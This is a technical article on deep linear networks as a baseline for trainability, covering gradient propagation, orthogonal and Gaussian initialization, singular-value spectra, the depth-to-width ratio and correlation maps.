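# Deep linear networks as a baseline for trainability: signal propagation, exact learning dynamics and the cost in expressivity

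## Deep linear networks and the vanishing-gradient question

A deep linear network is a neural network without nonlinear activation functions. Its layers are matrices that multiply out to a single matrix, the end-to-end matrix, so the network can compute only what one layer could. Training is still nonlinear, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. The learning process changes with every added layer, and theorists can solve it exactly for some starting weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists deep linear networks among the field's solvable models and compares such models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics.

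Until the mid-2000s, networks with many layers mostly trained badly. One common explanation was that the training signal faded or blew up on its way back to the early layers. The cause could be depth, the starting weights or the activation functions. A deep linear network has depth but no activation functions, which makes it a natural baseline.

### Layers, loss and the chain rule

A feedforward network takes an input vector $x$ and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, its weight matrix, and then applies a fixed function $\phi$, the activation function, to every entry of the result. With $h_0 = x$, layer $l$ computes

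$$h_l = \phi(W_l h_{l-1}), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L.$$

Here $L$ is the number of weight matrices. The width of a layer is the number of entries in $h_l$, written $n$ when all layers are equally wide. Most networks also add a constant to each entry, which does not affect the argument. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Two traditional activation functions are the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Both curves flatten for large positive or negative $z$. A unit is saturated when it is on a flat part of the curve, where changing its input barely changes its output.

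Training requires a loss $E$, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, for instance the sum of squared differences. The gradient of the loss lists how fast $E$ changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its gradient,

$$W_l \leftarrow W_l - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial W_l},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and repeats this many times. A weight with a gradient close to zero hardly moves.

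Backpropagation is the standard way of computing these gradients, and it is just the chain rule, applied from the output backwards. Let $\delta_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations $h_l$, the error signal at layer $l$. A small change in $h_{l-1}$ causes a small change in $h_l$, and the matrix that converts the one into the other is the layer's Jacobian, $J_l = D_l W_l$, where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of $\phi$ at each unit. The chain rule gives $\delta_{l-1} = J_l^T \delta_l$, and repeating the step down to the first layer gives

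$$\delta_1 = J_2^T J_3^T \cdots J_L^T \, \delta_L.$$

The gradient for the first weight matrix is $D_1 \delta_1 x^T$, so it contains the Jacobians of all the later layers, multiplied together.

For example, in a chain of fifty weights with one unit per layer, no activation function and every weight equal to 0.9, the first weight's gradient is the output error times the input times $0.9^{49} \approx 0.006$. If every weight is 1.1 instead, the last factor is about 107. A gradient vanishes when it shrinks exponentially with the number of layers it has passed through, and it explodes when it grows exponentially.

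### What a matrix does to lengths

With more than one unit per layer, a single growth factor no longer describes a layer, because a matrix can stretch some directions while it shrinks others. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Consider two matrices:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

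$Q$ is a rotation by 90 degrees. It sends the vector (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. It preserves all lengths and angles, so both of its singular values are 1. Square matrices that preserve lengths and angles are called orthogonal. They satisfy $Q^TQ = I$, and any product of them is also orthogonal. $A$ turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 1.4 and 0.2, which are the singular values of $A$.

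The numbers in $A$ are chosen so that a vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction has an average squared length of $(1.4^2 + 0.2^2)/2 = 1$ after multiplication by $A$, exactly as for $Q$. The average size of the signal after one layer therefore doesn't distinguish the two matrices. But ten layers of $A$ multiply the first coordinate by about 29 and the second by about one ten-millionth, while ten layers of $Q$ preserve every length. The same stretching and shrinking occurs in the backward pass, since a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values.

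A layer can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can shrink all directions equally, as $0.9Q$ does, or it can preserve size on average but stretch some directions and shrink others, as $A$ does.

### How the problem came to light

The first analyses concerned recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their state back into themselves. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) point out in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that such a network, unrolled in time, is a very deep feedforward network whose layers share the same weights. An error at step 100 must pass back through a hundred copies of one layer to reach the input at step 1.

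In his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) had already analysed how the error flows back through a network. He showed that a product of slopes and weights scales the error, and that this product falls or rises exponentially. Since training usually starts from weights near zero, the product starts out tiny and learning takes very long. The exponential behaviour already appears in his first worked examples, which use linear units. In one of them, two units feed each other through fixed weights, and the error terms grow without bound once the product of the two weights exceeds 1 in absolute value. He adds that logistic units give a similar result.

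Logistic units do make things worse, and Hochreiter later quantified the effect in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25, so each step along a single path through the network multiplies the error by less than 1 unless the weight is at least 4 in absolute value. With weights of 1, less than a millionth of the error remains after ten steps. Larger weights don't solve the problem, because they push units into saturation, where the slope drops towards zero faster than the weight grows. A wide network has many paths whose contributions add up, so keeping weights below 4 does not guarantee that the total error shrinks. Hochreiter's guarantee of exponential decay for a network of $n$ units requires every weight to stay below $4/n$.

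Bengio and his co-authors gave a different reason, which concerns memory. They trained a single tanh neuron, connected to itself, to hold one bit of information while noise kept arriving, and found that training succeeded less often as the sequences got longer. The reason, according to their theorems, is that a network can hold a bit safely only if its state returns to the same region after each small disturbance. The effect of small changes therefore dies out over time, and so does the gradient, which measures that effect. They conclude that a network of this kind cannot be both robust to noise and efficiently trainable by gradient descent over long spans. The result is strong but narrow. It depends on the nonlinearity, since a stable linear system has only one resting state, at zero, and cannot store a bit by settling into one of two. For ordinary feedforward networks, they said only that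 related problems may occur.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, studied that case in networks with one to five hidden layers of a thousand units each. In sigmoid networks the last hidden layer quickly saturated at outputs near 0, and with five hidden layers it stayed there throughout training. The usual initialization at the time also weakened the error signal. It drew each weight uniformly from between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives a variance of $1/(3n)$. As long as units operate on the nearly linear part of their activation function, each layer then cuts the variance of the error signal to a third, and five such layers cut it by a factor of 243. Glorot and Bengio credit Bradley, who had already found the shrinking error signal in networks with linear activations in a 2009 doctoral thesis.

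Their measurements also showed that, with the old recipe, the weight gradients were about the same size in every layer at the start of training, even though the error signal shrank towards the input. This is because a weight's gradient is the error signal multiplied by the activation coming in from below. Early layers receive a weak error signal and a strong activation, late layers the reverse, and with equal widths and equal weight variances the two effects cancel. Similarly, in the chain of fifty weights above, the gradient of every weight, including the last, contains $0.9^{49}$. "Early layers do not learn" is a poor description of such cases, because the gradient of the entire network shrinks with depth.

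The final results made it hard to single out one cause. On a synthetic shape-recognition task, tanh networks with five hidden layers and the old starting weights had a test error of 27.15%. Rescaling the starting weights reduced it to 15.60%. Keeping the old weights but replacing tanh with softsign, a similar curve that flattens more gently, reduced it almost as much, to 16.27%. Sigmoid networks had an error of 82.61%. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the same choices made little difference. The tanh and softsign networks all had errors between 1.64% and 1.76%, and the sigmoid network had an error of 2.21%.

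### Removing the nonlinearity

These experiments don't separate four possible causes: depth itself, the size of the weights, the spread of their singular values, and activation functions that saturate. These are hard to vary one at a time in a nonlinear network, where larger weights, for example, also push units further into saturation. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) mentions another explanation current at the time, that training gets stuck in poor local minima, meaning weight settings that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere.

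Setting $\phi(z) = z$ removes the slopes from the problem. Every $D_l$ becomes the identity, each layer's Jacobian is its weight matrix, and the network's output is $W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x$. For a single example with target $y$ and loss $\tfrac12\|y - W_L\cdots W_1x\|^2$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial W_l} = -\,(W_L \cdots W_{l+1})^T \,(y - W_L \cdots W_1 x)\,(W_{l-1} \cdots W_1 x)^T.$$

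The bracket in the middle is the output error. The product to its left carries that error back to layer $l$, and the product to its right carries the input forward to the same layer. Saxe and colleagues give the same expression for a whole training set. (They count layers of neurons where $L$ counts matrices, so their three-layer network has $L = 2$.) Nothing in the formula can saturate, but it still contains long products of matrices, and each layer's step still depends on the current weights of all the others.

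The remaining causes can now be varied separately. Multiplying every weight by a constant changes the size but not the relative spread. To vary the spread at a fixed average size, one can compare two kinds of random starting matrix. In a scaled Gaussian matrix, each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance $1/n$, which preserves squared length on average but gives unequal singular values, as with $A$ above. A random orthogonal matrix preserves squared length exactly, and its singular values are all equal. If gradients still vanished in a deep linear network made of orthogonal matrices, depth would be the only remaining cause.

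At the start of training, a deep linear network with orthogonal weight matrices does not lose its gradients. The product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the error signal reaches the first layer with its length unchanged, however deep the network is. The product of scaled Gaussian matrices becomes more lopsided with every layer. In numerical experiments by Saxe et al., most of its singular values shrank to almost nothing while a few became very large. This suggests that depth compounds the effect of each layer, and harms gradients only when individual layers shrink, stretch or distort what passes through them.

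A training difficulty that appears in a deep linear network does not require a nonlinearity. When a difficulty appears only in the nonlinear network, its cause is harder to identify. Saturation may be responsible, but the linear network may also avoid the difficulty by solving an easier problem, since it can only fit a linear function.

*The exploding gradient problem demystified* (Philipp, Song and Carbonell, 2017) shows that exponentially growing Jacobians do not by themselves make a network untrainable. In any network that trains well, one can rescale each layer and its weights by a constant raised to a power that depends on the layer's position, which can make the Jacobians grow arbitrarily fast. If each layer's gradient is rescaled to match, training proceeds exactly as before. A separate learning rate for each layer can therefore compensate for some extreme gradients. It helps much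 less with distortion, where gradients have shrunk in some directions and grown in others, because a single learning rate scales every direction in a layer equally.

Healthy gradients at the start also do not guarantee fast learning afterwards. Gradient descent generally makes orthogonal weight matrices non-orthogonal, which changes the products in the gradient formula. The time a deep linear network takes to learn therefore depends on the whole path of the weights, which can be calculated from the exact solutions for certain starting points.

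## How signals and gradients pass through a chain of matrices

The gradient formula for a single example extends to a whole training set. Take inputs $x_\mu$ with targets $y_\mu$ and collect them in two correlation matrices,

$$\Sigma_{xx} = \sum_\mu x_\mu x_\mu^T, \qquad \Sigma_{yx} = \sum_\mu y_\mu x_\mu^T .$$

If the loss is half the summed squared error, the gradient, which Saxe and colleagues write in an equivalent form, is

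$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial W_l} = -\,B_l^T\, R\, F_l^T, \qquad B_l = W_L \cdots W_{l+1}, \quad F_l = W_{l-1} \cdots W_1,$$

$$R = \Sigma_{yx} - W_L \cdots W_1\, \Sigma_{xx}.$$

$F_l$ carries inputs forward to layer $l$, and $B_l^T$ carries errors back to it. The error matrix $R$ is zero when the end-to-end matrix fits the data as well as any matrix can. $R$ is the same for every layer, so all differences between the layers' gradients come from $B_l$ and $F_l$. Together, these two products contain the other $L-1$ weight matrices. All of them are in $B_1$ for the first layer and in $F_L$ for the last, while a middle layer has about half in each product.

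### One gain per layer

If the earlier chain with one unit per layer has $L = 100$ weights that all equal $w$, a signal that crosses it is multiplied by $w^{100}$, which is $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ for $w = 0.9$ and about 14,000 for $w = 1.1$. The gradient with respect to any one weight contains the product of the other 99, $w^{99}$, which is $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ or about 12,500 for these two values of $w$. At $w = 1$, the chain leaves both the signal and the gradient unchanged. To keep $w^{100}$ between one half and 2, $w$ has to lie between 0.993 and 1.007.

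When the chain explodes, the gradient grows by more than the factor of 12,500, because the network's growing output also enlarges the error $R$. If $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$ are both 1 and $w = 1.1$, then $R$ is about −13,800 and the gradient is about 170 million. When the chain vanishes, the error does not compound the effect in this way, because the output is close to zero and $R$ stays close to $\Sigma_{yx}$.

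In a chain of 100 logistic units with weights of 1, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is at most $4^{-100}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, because the slope of each unit never exceeds 1/4. This is smaller than the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format, so a computer using that format would store the gradient as zero. In the linear chain with the same weights, the gradient is 1. The linear chain's gain is also the same for every input, whereas the gain of a logistic unit depends on its input.

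### Orthogonal layers and dynamical isometry

The closest equivalent of $w = 1$ in a wide network is an orthogonal matrix in every layer. $B_l$ and $F_l$ are then orthogonal too. A common measure of the size of a matrix is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying a matrix by an orthogonal one from the left preserves the length of each column, and multiplying from the right preserves the length of each row, so neither changes the norm. Therefore

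$$\left\| \frac{\partial E}{\partial W_l} \right\|_F = \left\| B_l^T R\, F_l^T \right\|_F = \| R \|_F$$

for every layer $l$ and every depth $L$. The singular values of the gradient are also those of $R$, so no part of the error fades relative to another. Nor does $R$ itself depend on depth in any systematic way. A product of independent, uniformly random orthogonal matrices is again a uniformly random orthogonal matrix, so at the start of training the end-to-end matrix of a thousand layers has the same distribution as that of one layer.

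The argument holds only for square matrices, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs maps some directions to zero whatever its weights are.

One can also follow what a gradient step does to the function the network computes. If every layer takes a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the end-to-end matrix changes by approximately

$$\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} B_l B_l^T\, R\, F_l^T F_l .$$

With orthogonal layers, all the products $B_l B_l^T$ and $F_l^T F_l$ are the identity, so the sum is $\eta L R$. The end-to-end matrix moves in the same direction as a one-layer network would, with a step $L$ times as long. If the layers are not orthogonal, these products rescale the components of the error $R$. A component along a direction that $B_l$ and $F_l$ shrink hardly affects the step, however large it is.

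Saxe and colleagues named the property that makes orthogonal networks behave this way dynamical isometry. It requires the product of Jacobians to preserve lengths and angles, up to one overall constant, in as many directions as possible. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, define it as all singular values of the input-to-output Jacobian being close to 1. They contrast it with the weaker condition that the mean of the squared singular values be 1, which preserves the squared length of a randomly chosen error vector on average, though particular error vectors may still grow or shrink a great deal.

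The Jacobian of a deep linear network is its end-to-end matrix, so it is the same for every input, whereas a nonlinear network's Jacobian varies with the input. A single set of singular values therefore describes how the network scales signals and gradients. If every layer is orthogonal, these singular values are all exactly 1.

### What happens to the singular values of Gaussian layers

Most practitioners start from independent random weights instead. If the entries of an $n \times n$ matrix $W$ are independent zero-mean Gaussians with variance $C_W/n$, then for a fixed vector $v$, each entry of $Wv$ is Gaussian with variance $C_W \|v\|^2/n$, and the average squared length of $Wv$ is $C_W\|v\|^2$. A chain of $L$ independent layers therefore multiplies the average squared length by $C_W^L$. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, call $C_W = 1$ the critical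 value, because any other choice makes the signal grow or decay exponentially with depth. Setting $C_W = 1$ gives the scaled Gaussian initialization, which satisfies the weaker of the two conditions exactly.

Scaled Gaussian initialization does not achieve dynamical isometry. Saxe and colleagues computed 500 products of random 1000-by-1000 matrices of this kind for each depth (half a million singular values) and saw most singular values collapse while a few grew very large. Such a product preserves the length of a typical random vector only by strongly amplifying the vector's component in a few directions and nearly erasing the rest. Errors propagating back to the early layers are distorted in the same way.

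Theory has since put numbers on both ends of the spectrum. For Gaussian layers in the limit of infinite width, Pennington and colleagues give the largest squared singular value of the product as

$$s_{\max}^2 = \frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L},$$

which is close to $eL$ for a deep network, with $e \approx 2.718$. The largest singular value is therefore 2 for a single matrix, about 5.3 for ten and about 16.5 for a hundred. The squared singular values have a mean of 1 at every depth, but their variance equals $L$. According to the formula for their density, only about 3% of the singular values exceed 1 at $L = 100$.

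The other end of the spectrum shrinks much faster. Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, prove that when $L$ and $n$ are both large, the numbers $s_i^{2/L}$ are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the singular values then lie below roughly $2^{-L/2}$. For $L = 100$ this is about $10^{-15}$, and about nine in ten singular values lie below 0.01. Earlier work had found the same limiting distribution by taking depth and width to infinity one after the other. Hanin and Paouris let both grow together, at any relative rate, and bound the error at finite sizes.

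These figures also show how many directions take part in carrying the signal. One measure of this number, which Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*, use as a lower bound on rank, is

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4} .$$

The effective number of directions $r$ equals $n$ when all singular values are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. For the Gaussian product, the average of $s_i^2$ is 1 and the variance of $s_i^2$ is $L$, so the average of $s_i^4$ is $L + 1$. This gives $r = n/(L+1)$ when the network is much wider than it is deep. A network of width 1000 with 100 Gaussian layers therefore passes its signal through the equivalent of about ten directions. Extrapolated beyond that range, the formula gives a single direction when the depth is about equal to the width.

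### The length of a single signal

At infinite width, a given input keeps its length however widely the singular values spread. The input has small components along all the singular directions, so its squared length after the last layer is multiplied by the average of all the squared singular values, which is 1. At finite width, the average runs over only $n$ directions, a few of which dominate, and it varies from one random draw of the weights to the next.

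For Gaussian weights the exact distribution takes a few lines to derive. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1. The entries of $W_1u$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/n$, whatever direction $u$ points in. Their squares add up to $\chi^2_n/n$, where $\chi^2_n$ stands for a chi-squared variable with $n$ degrees of freedom, the sum of the squares of $n$ independent standard Gaussian variables. The second layer multiplies the squared length by another factor of this kind. The new factor is independent of the first one, because its distribution does not depend on the direction of the incoming vector. After $L$ layers,

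$$\| W_L \cdots W_1 u \|^2 \;=\; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\chi^2_{n,l}}{n} \quad \text{in distribution.}$$

Each factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of $2/n$. Since the factors are independent, their product has a mean of exactly 1 and a variance of $(1 + 2/n)^L - 1$, which is about $2L/n$ when $2L/n$ is small.

Multiplying many factors that average 1 usually gives a result below 1. An increase of 10% followed by a decrease of 10% leaves 99% of the original amount. For a factor $1 + z$ with small $z$, the logarithm is about $z - z^2/2$, so a factor with mean 1 and variance $2/n$ has an average logarithm of about $-1/n$. The variance of the logarithm is about $2/n$. Adding up $L$ independent logarithms gives, by the central limit theorem,

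$$\ln \| W_L \cdots W_1 u \|^2 \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\!\left( -\frac{L}{n},\; \frac{2L}{n} \right).$$

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this law also holds for non-Gaussian weights, provided their distribution is symmetric and has the right variance, finite higher moments and no single value that occurs with positive probability. The shape of the distribution matters only through its fourth moment, which appears in a small correction from the first layer. Uniformly distributed weights of variance $1/n$ therefore behave in nearly the same way as Gaussian ones.

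With a width of 100, the law gives the following squared lengths for an input of length 1:

| Depth $L$ | $L/n$ | Mean | Median | Middle 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 to 2.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.023 to 5.9 |
| 1000 | 10 | 1 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ to 0.29 |

At $L = 1000$ only about one draw in eighty has a squared length above 1, but the mean is still 1 because a few draws are enormous. Half of the mean comes from networks with squared lengths above 22,000, which make up about four draws in a million. Someone who averaged a thousand draws would usually get a number well below 1, and might conclude that the weights were too small. Larger weights would raise the median, but they would also scale up the rare large draws and would not narrow the spread.

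Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, describe the same behaviour as a random process over the layers. Each layer multiplies the squared length by 1 plus a random disturbance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Infinite-width analyses drop this disturbance because it vanishes in any single layer as $n$ grows. But when the number of layers grows in proportion to $n$, the combined effect of the disturbances does not vanish. In the limit, the squared length follows geometric Brownian motion, with $L/n$ as time.

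The same law applies to gradients. The transpose of a Gaussian matrix is a Gaussian matrix with the same variance, so an error vector changes in length going backward just as an input does going forward. For a single example, the size of the gradient for layer $l$ is the length of the error after $L - l$ backward steps times the length of the input after $l - 1$ forward steps. If we treat the output error as fixed, the squared size contains $L - 1$ independent chi-squared factors for every $l$, so gradient sizes have the same distribution in all layers. In the table's deepest network, the gradient is typically tiny in every layer, including the last.

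Activation functions can make the fluctuations larger. Hanin and Nica's theorem also covers networks with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the weights have variance $2/n$ to make up for the lost half of the signal, the log squared length of an error vector has a mean of $-2.5L/n$ and a variance of $5L/n$. When depth and width are equal, the median squared length is about 0.08, compared with 0.37 in the linear network. In this comparison, the matrices alone account for two fifths of the variance, and switching units off at random accounts for the rest.

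### How different inputs end up on one line

A network also has to keep different inputs apart. Two inputs $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$ span a parallelogram with area $\|a\|\,\|b\| \sin\theta$, so we can find the angle after each layer by tracking the area and the two lengths.

A Gaussian layer multiplies the squared length of $a$ by $\chi^2_n/n$. For the area, only the part of $b$ perpendicular to $a$ counts. The layer turns this part into a random vector in $n$ dimensions, independent of the image of $a$. Its component along the image of $a$ adds nothing to the area, which leaves $n - 1$ dimensions. The squared area therefore changes by a factor of $\chi^2_n/n$ times an independent factor of $\chi^2_{n-1}/n$. Taking logarithms, and subtracting those of the two lengths from that of the area, gives the average change per layer:

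$$\mathbb{E}\,[\Delta \ln \sin\theta] \;=\; \tfrac12 \left( \mathbb{E} \ln \chi^2_{n-1} - \mathbb{E} \ln \chi^2_n \right) \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{2n}.$$

The sine of the angle thus typically shrinks as $e^{-L/2n}$, and so does the angle itself once it is small. In a network of width 100, two inputs that start at a right angle are typically about 37 degrees apart after 100 layers and about 0.4 degrees apart after 1000, although individual draws vary widely. More precisely, the two images approach a common line, along which they may point in the same direction or in opposite directions.

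By contrast, Roberts and colleagues find that at $C_W = 1$ each layer exactly preserves the average inner product of the two signals. For perpendicular inputs, this average remains zero at any depth because networks in which the signals end up pointing the same way cancel those in which they end up opposed. As with the lengths, the average describes almost none of the individual networks.

Areas and volumes are also the standard route to the growth rates of singular values. Forrester (2012), in *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices*, explains the principle: the growth rate of an area is the sum of the two largest growth rates, that of a three-dimensional volume is the sum of the three largest, and so on. He credits Newman with the exact rates for real Gaussian matrices. With entries of variance $1/n$, the $k$-th largest singular value of a very long product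 changes per layer by a factor whose logarithm is

$$\mu_k = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E} \ln \frac{\chi^2_{n-k+1}}{n}.$$

The difference between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ is about $1/(2n)$, the same rate at which the two inputs approach a common line. For products of finite length, Hanin and Paouris show that once $L$ is much larger than $n \ln n$, the largest singular value exceeds the second largest by a factor of at least $e^{cL/n}$ with high probability, for some constant $c > 0$. Relative to its largest singular value, the end-to-end matrix is then close to a matrix of rank one, which sends every input to the same line.

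Daneshmand and colleagues call this rank collapse, and they call its effect on the gradients directional gradient vanishing. If all inputs reach the last hidden layer on one line, the gradient for the weights of any given output unit points in the same direction for every training example, except for its sign. Rescaling the gradients does not fix this, because it changes only their size.

Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, provably do not prevent rank collapse in a linear network. A product of factors $I + \gamma W_l$ with Gaussian $W_l$ and a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, divided by its norm, still approaches rank one as the depth $L$ grows. Shrinking $\gamma$ in proportion to $1/L$ avoids this, but then each layer gets closer to the identity as the network gets deeper. Batch normalization, which rescales the activity of each unit across a batch of examples,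 works better. Under some technical assumptions, it keeps the rank at or above a constant times the square root of the width, at any depth.

Their training experiments are weaker evidence for the linear mechanism. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, ReLU networks of width 128 without normalization barely learned in 75 passes through the data if they had more than about ten layers, and the rank of their hidden activity had already collapsed before training. But ten layers at width 128 give a depth-to-width ratio of only 0.08, at which a linear network with Gaussian weights would hardly change the angle between two inputs. ReLU layers push inputs together even at infinite width, as Li and colleagues point out, so most of the collapse in these experiments probably comes from the activation function. When Daneshmand and colleagues first trained unnormalized networks to raise the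 rank of their hidden activity, even very deep ones could then learn, which suggests that rank matters for training, whatever reduces it.

Separated singular values may also simplify learning. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) studies products of Gaussian matrices in which fixed random gates switch some units off, as ReLU does for a given input. They prove that the leading singular values of such products also grow or shrink at distinct exponential rates. When the values are far enough apart, the leading singular vectors of the partial products line up. They argue that each singular value then evolves almost independently during training, which usually requires specially prepared starting weights. They support this last step with experiments but do not prove it.

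### The ratio of depth to width

The spread of the singular values grows with depth at any width, but changes in the length of a given input, or in the angle between two given inputs, depend on $L/n$. A network with ten layers of a thousand units has a ratio of 0.01, and the squared length of a signal varies by only about 14% from draw to draw. Its singular values range from nearly zero to about 5.3, so it lacks dynamical isometry, but it still carries typical inputs and errors well. In a network with a thousand layers of ten units, the ratio is 100 and the median squared length is below $10^{-43}$.

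For this reason, statements about very large networks depend on how the limit is taken. Hanin and Nica point out that if the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, the log squared length goes to zero and the signal keeps its length, whereas if the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the signal dies out. The log-normal law appears only when both grow in proportion, with their ratio as its single parameter. According to *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026), the distribution of a linear network's outputs also depends on this ratio. It approaches a Gaussian if $L/n$ goes to zero, and a mixture of Gaussians with different variances if $L/n$ stays positive.

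The ratio also matters in nonlinear networks. Hanin (2023), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, calls $L/n$ the effective depth of a network. For a class of activation functions that includes tanh, with suitably chosen starting weights, he proves that the variance of the gradients in the first layer grows in proportion to this ratio. The version of the vanishing and exploding gradient problem that he studies occurs if and only if the ratio is large. Roberts and colleagues expect the best ratio to be small but not zero, because in their analysis an infinitely wide network of fixed depth cannot learn new internal representations of its data. The same finite-width effects that make signals fluctuate also make such learning possible.

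The rule that depth should stay well below width assumes that every layer has its own independent matrix. A linear recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step, so it repeatedly stretches the same directions most. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, derives an exact formula for the average squared length of the signal in such a network with complex Gaussian weights. The network departs from infinite-width behaviour after around $\sqrt{n}$ steps, long before $n$. The average also grows, reaching about 9 after 30 steps at width 100, whereas it stays at 1 with independent layers. With real Gaussian weights, it grows at least as much under mild conditions on the inputs. Gradients follow the same law as signals.

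With orthogonal weights, every chi-squared factor in the derivations above becomes exactly 1, so the lengths of signals and the angles between them stay the same at any depth and width. This holds even if all layers share one matrix, since every power of an orthogonal matrix is orthogonal. Saxe and colleagues found a matching difference in training time between orthogonal and Gaussian starting weights on MNIST, and later convergence theorems compare the two over the whole of training.

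## The correlation map and why linear layers leave it unchanged

Orthogonal layers preserve the angle between any two inputs exactly, and wide Gaussian layers without activation functions change it only slowly. Most nonlinear layers change it much faster. For a wide random layer, the Q map describes how lengths change, and the correlation map, or C map, describes how angles change. Both maps grew out of the work of Saxe and colleagues and of *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole et al., 2016), which studied long chains of identical layers. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard et al., 2021) extended them to networks whose layers differ and whose connections branch and rejoin.

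### Two maps for a random layer

A signal $h$ with $n$ entries has the mean squared activation $q = \|h\|^2/n$. If $h$ and $h'$ are the signals of two inputs at the same layer, their cosine similarity is

$$c = \frac{h^T h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}.$$

It equals 1 if the two signals point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.

Suppose that the next layer has independent Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$ and no biases. Each of its units computes one weighted sum $u$ of the entries of $h$ and, with the same weights, one weighted sum $u'$ of the entries of $h'$. Over the random draw of the weights, $u$ and $u'$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $q$ and $q'$, and covariance $c\sqrt{qq'}$. Different units have independent weights, so a wide layer contains many independent draws from this one distribution. The average of $\phi(u)^2$ over the units is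 then close to its expected value, and so is the average of $\phi(u)\phi(u')$. This gives the two maps:

$$Q(q) = \mathbb{E}\,[\phi(u)^2], \qquad C(c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')]}{\sqrt{Q(q)\,Q(q')}}.$$

$Q$ maps the mean squared activation before the layer to its value after the layer, and $C$ does the same for the cosine similarity. In general, $C$ also depends on $q$ and $q'$. But if all inputs have the same length, $q$ and $q'$ are equal at every layer, and $C$ becomes a function of $c$ alone. The C map of a whole chain is the composition of its layers' C maps.

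### The linear case

Let $\phi(u) = gu$ for some constant gain $g$. Then $Q(q) = g^2 q$, and the expected product of the two activations is $g^2 c\sqrt{qq'}$. The layer multiplies both variances and the covariance by the same factor, which cancels:

$$C(c) = \frac{g^2\, c\,\sqrt{qq'}}{\sqrt{g^2 q \cdot g^2 q'}} = c.$$

The C map of a linear layer is the identity, so the C map of a network of $L$ linear layers is also the identity. For inputs of equal length, Martens and colleagues show that this still holds when the network has branches whose outputs are added together, if the branches do not share weights. The similarity after the addition is a weighted average of the branch similarities, which all equal the input similarity $c$.

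Among activation functions, only linear ones have this property. For inputs of equal length, one can write any C map as a power series

$$C(c) = b_0 + b_1 c + b_2 c^2 + \cdots$$

whose coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The coefficient $b_1$ is the share of the mean squared activation that comes from the linear part of $\phi$, and $b_0$ is the share that comes from its average value. If $C(c) = c$, then $b_1 = 1$, which leaves nothing for the nonlinear part. Martens and colleagues also prove an approximate version. The largest distance between $C(c)$ and $c$ lies between one quarter of $1 - b_1$ and twice $1 - b_1$, so a nearly linear activation function has a C map close to the identity and vice versa.

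### ReLU and erf layers

The ReLU's average output is positive, so $b_0$ is not zero. Its C map has a closed form that does not depend on $q$:

$$C(c) = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\,c}{\pi}.$$

Two perpendicular inputs have a similarity of $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ after one layer. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.49 after two layers, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. Even two exactly opposed inputs become perpendicular after one layer, because every unit that is active for one is inactive for the other, and their similarity then rises through the same values. After 100 layers, any two inputs have a similarity of at least 0.996, whatever it was at the start, so they are at most about 5 degrees apart.

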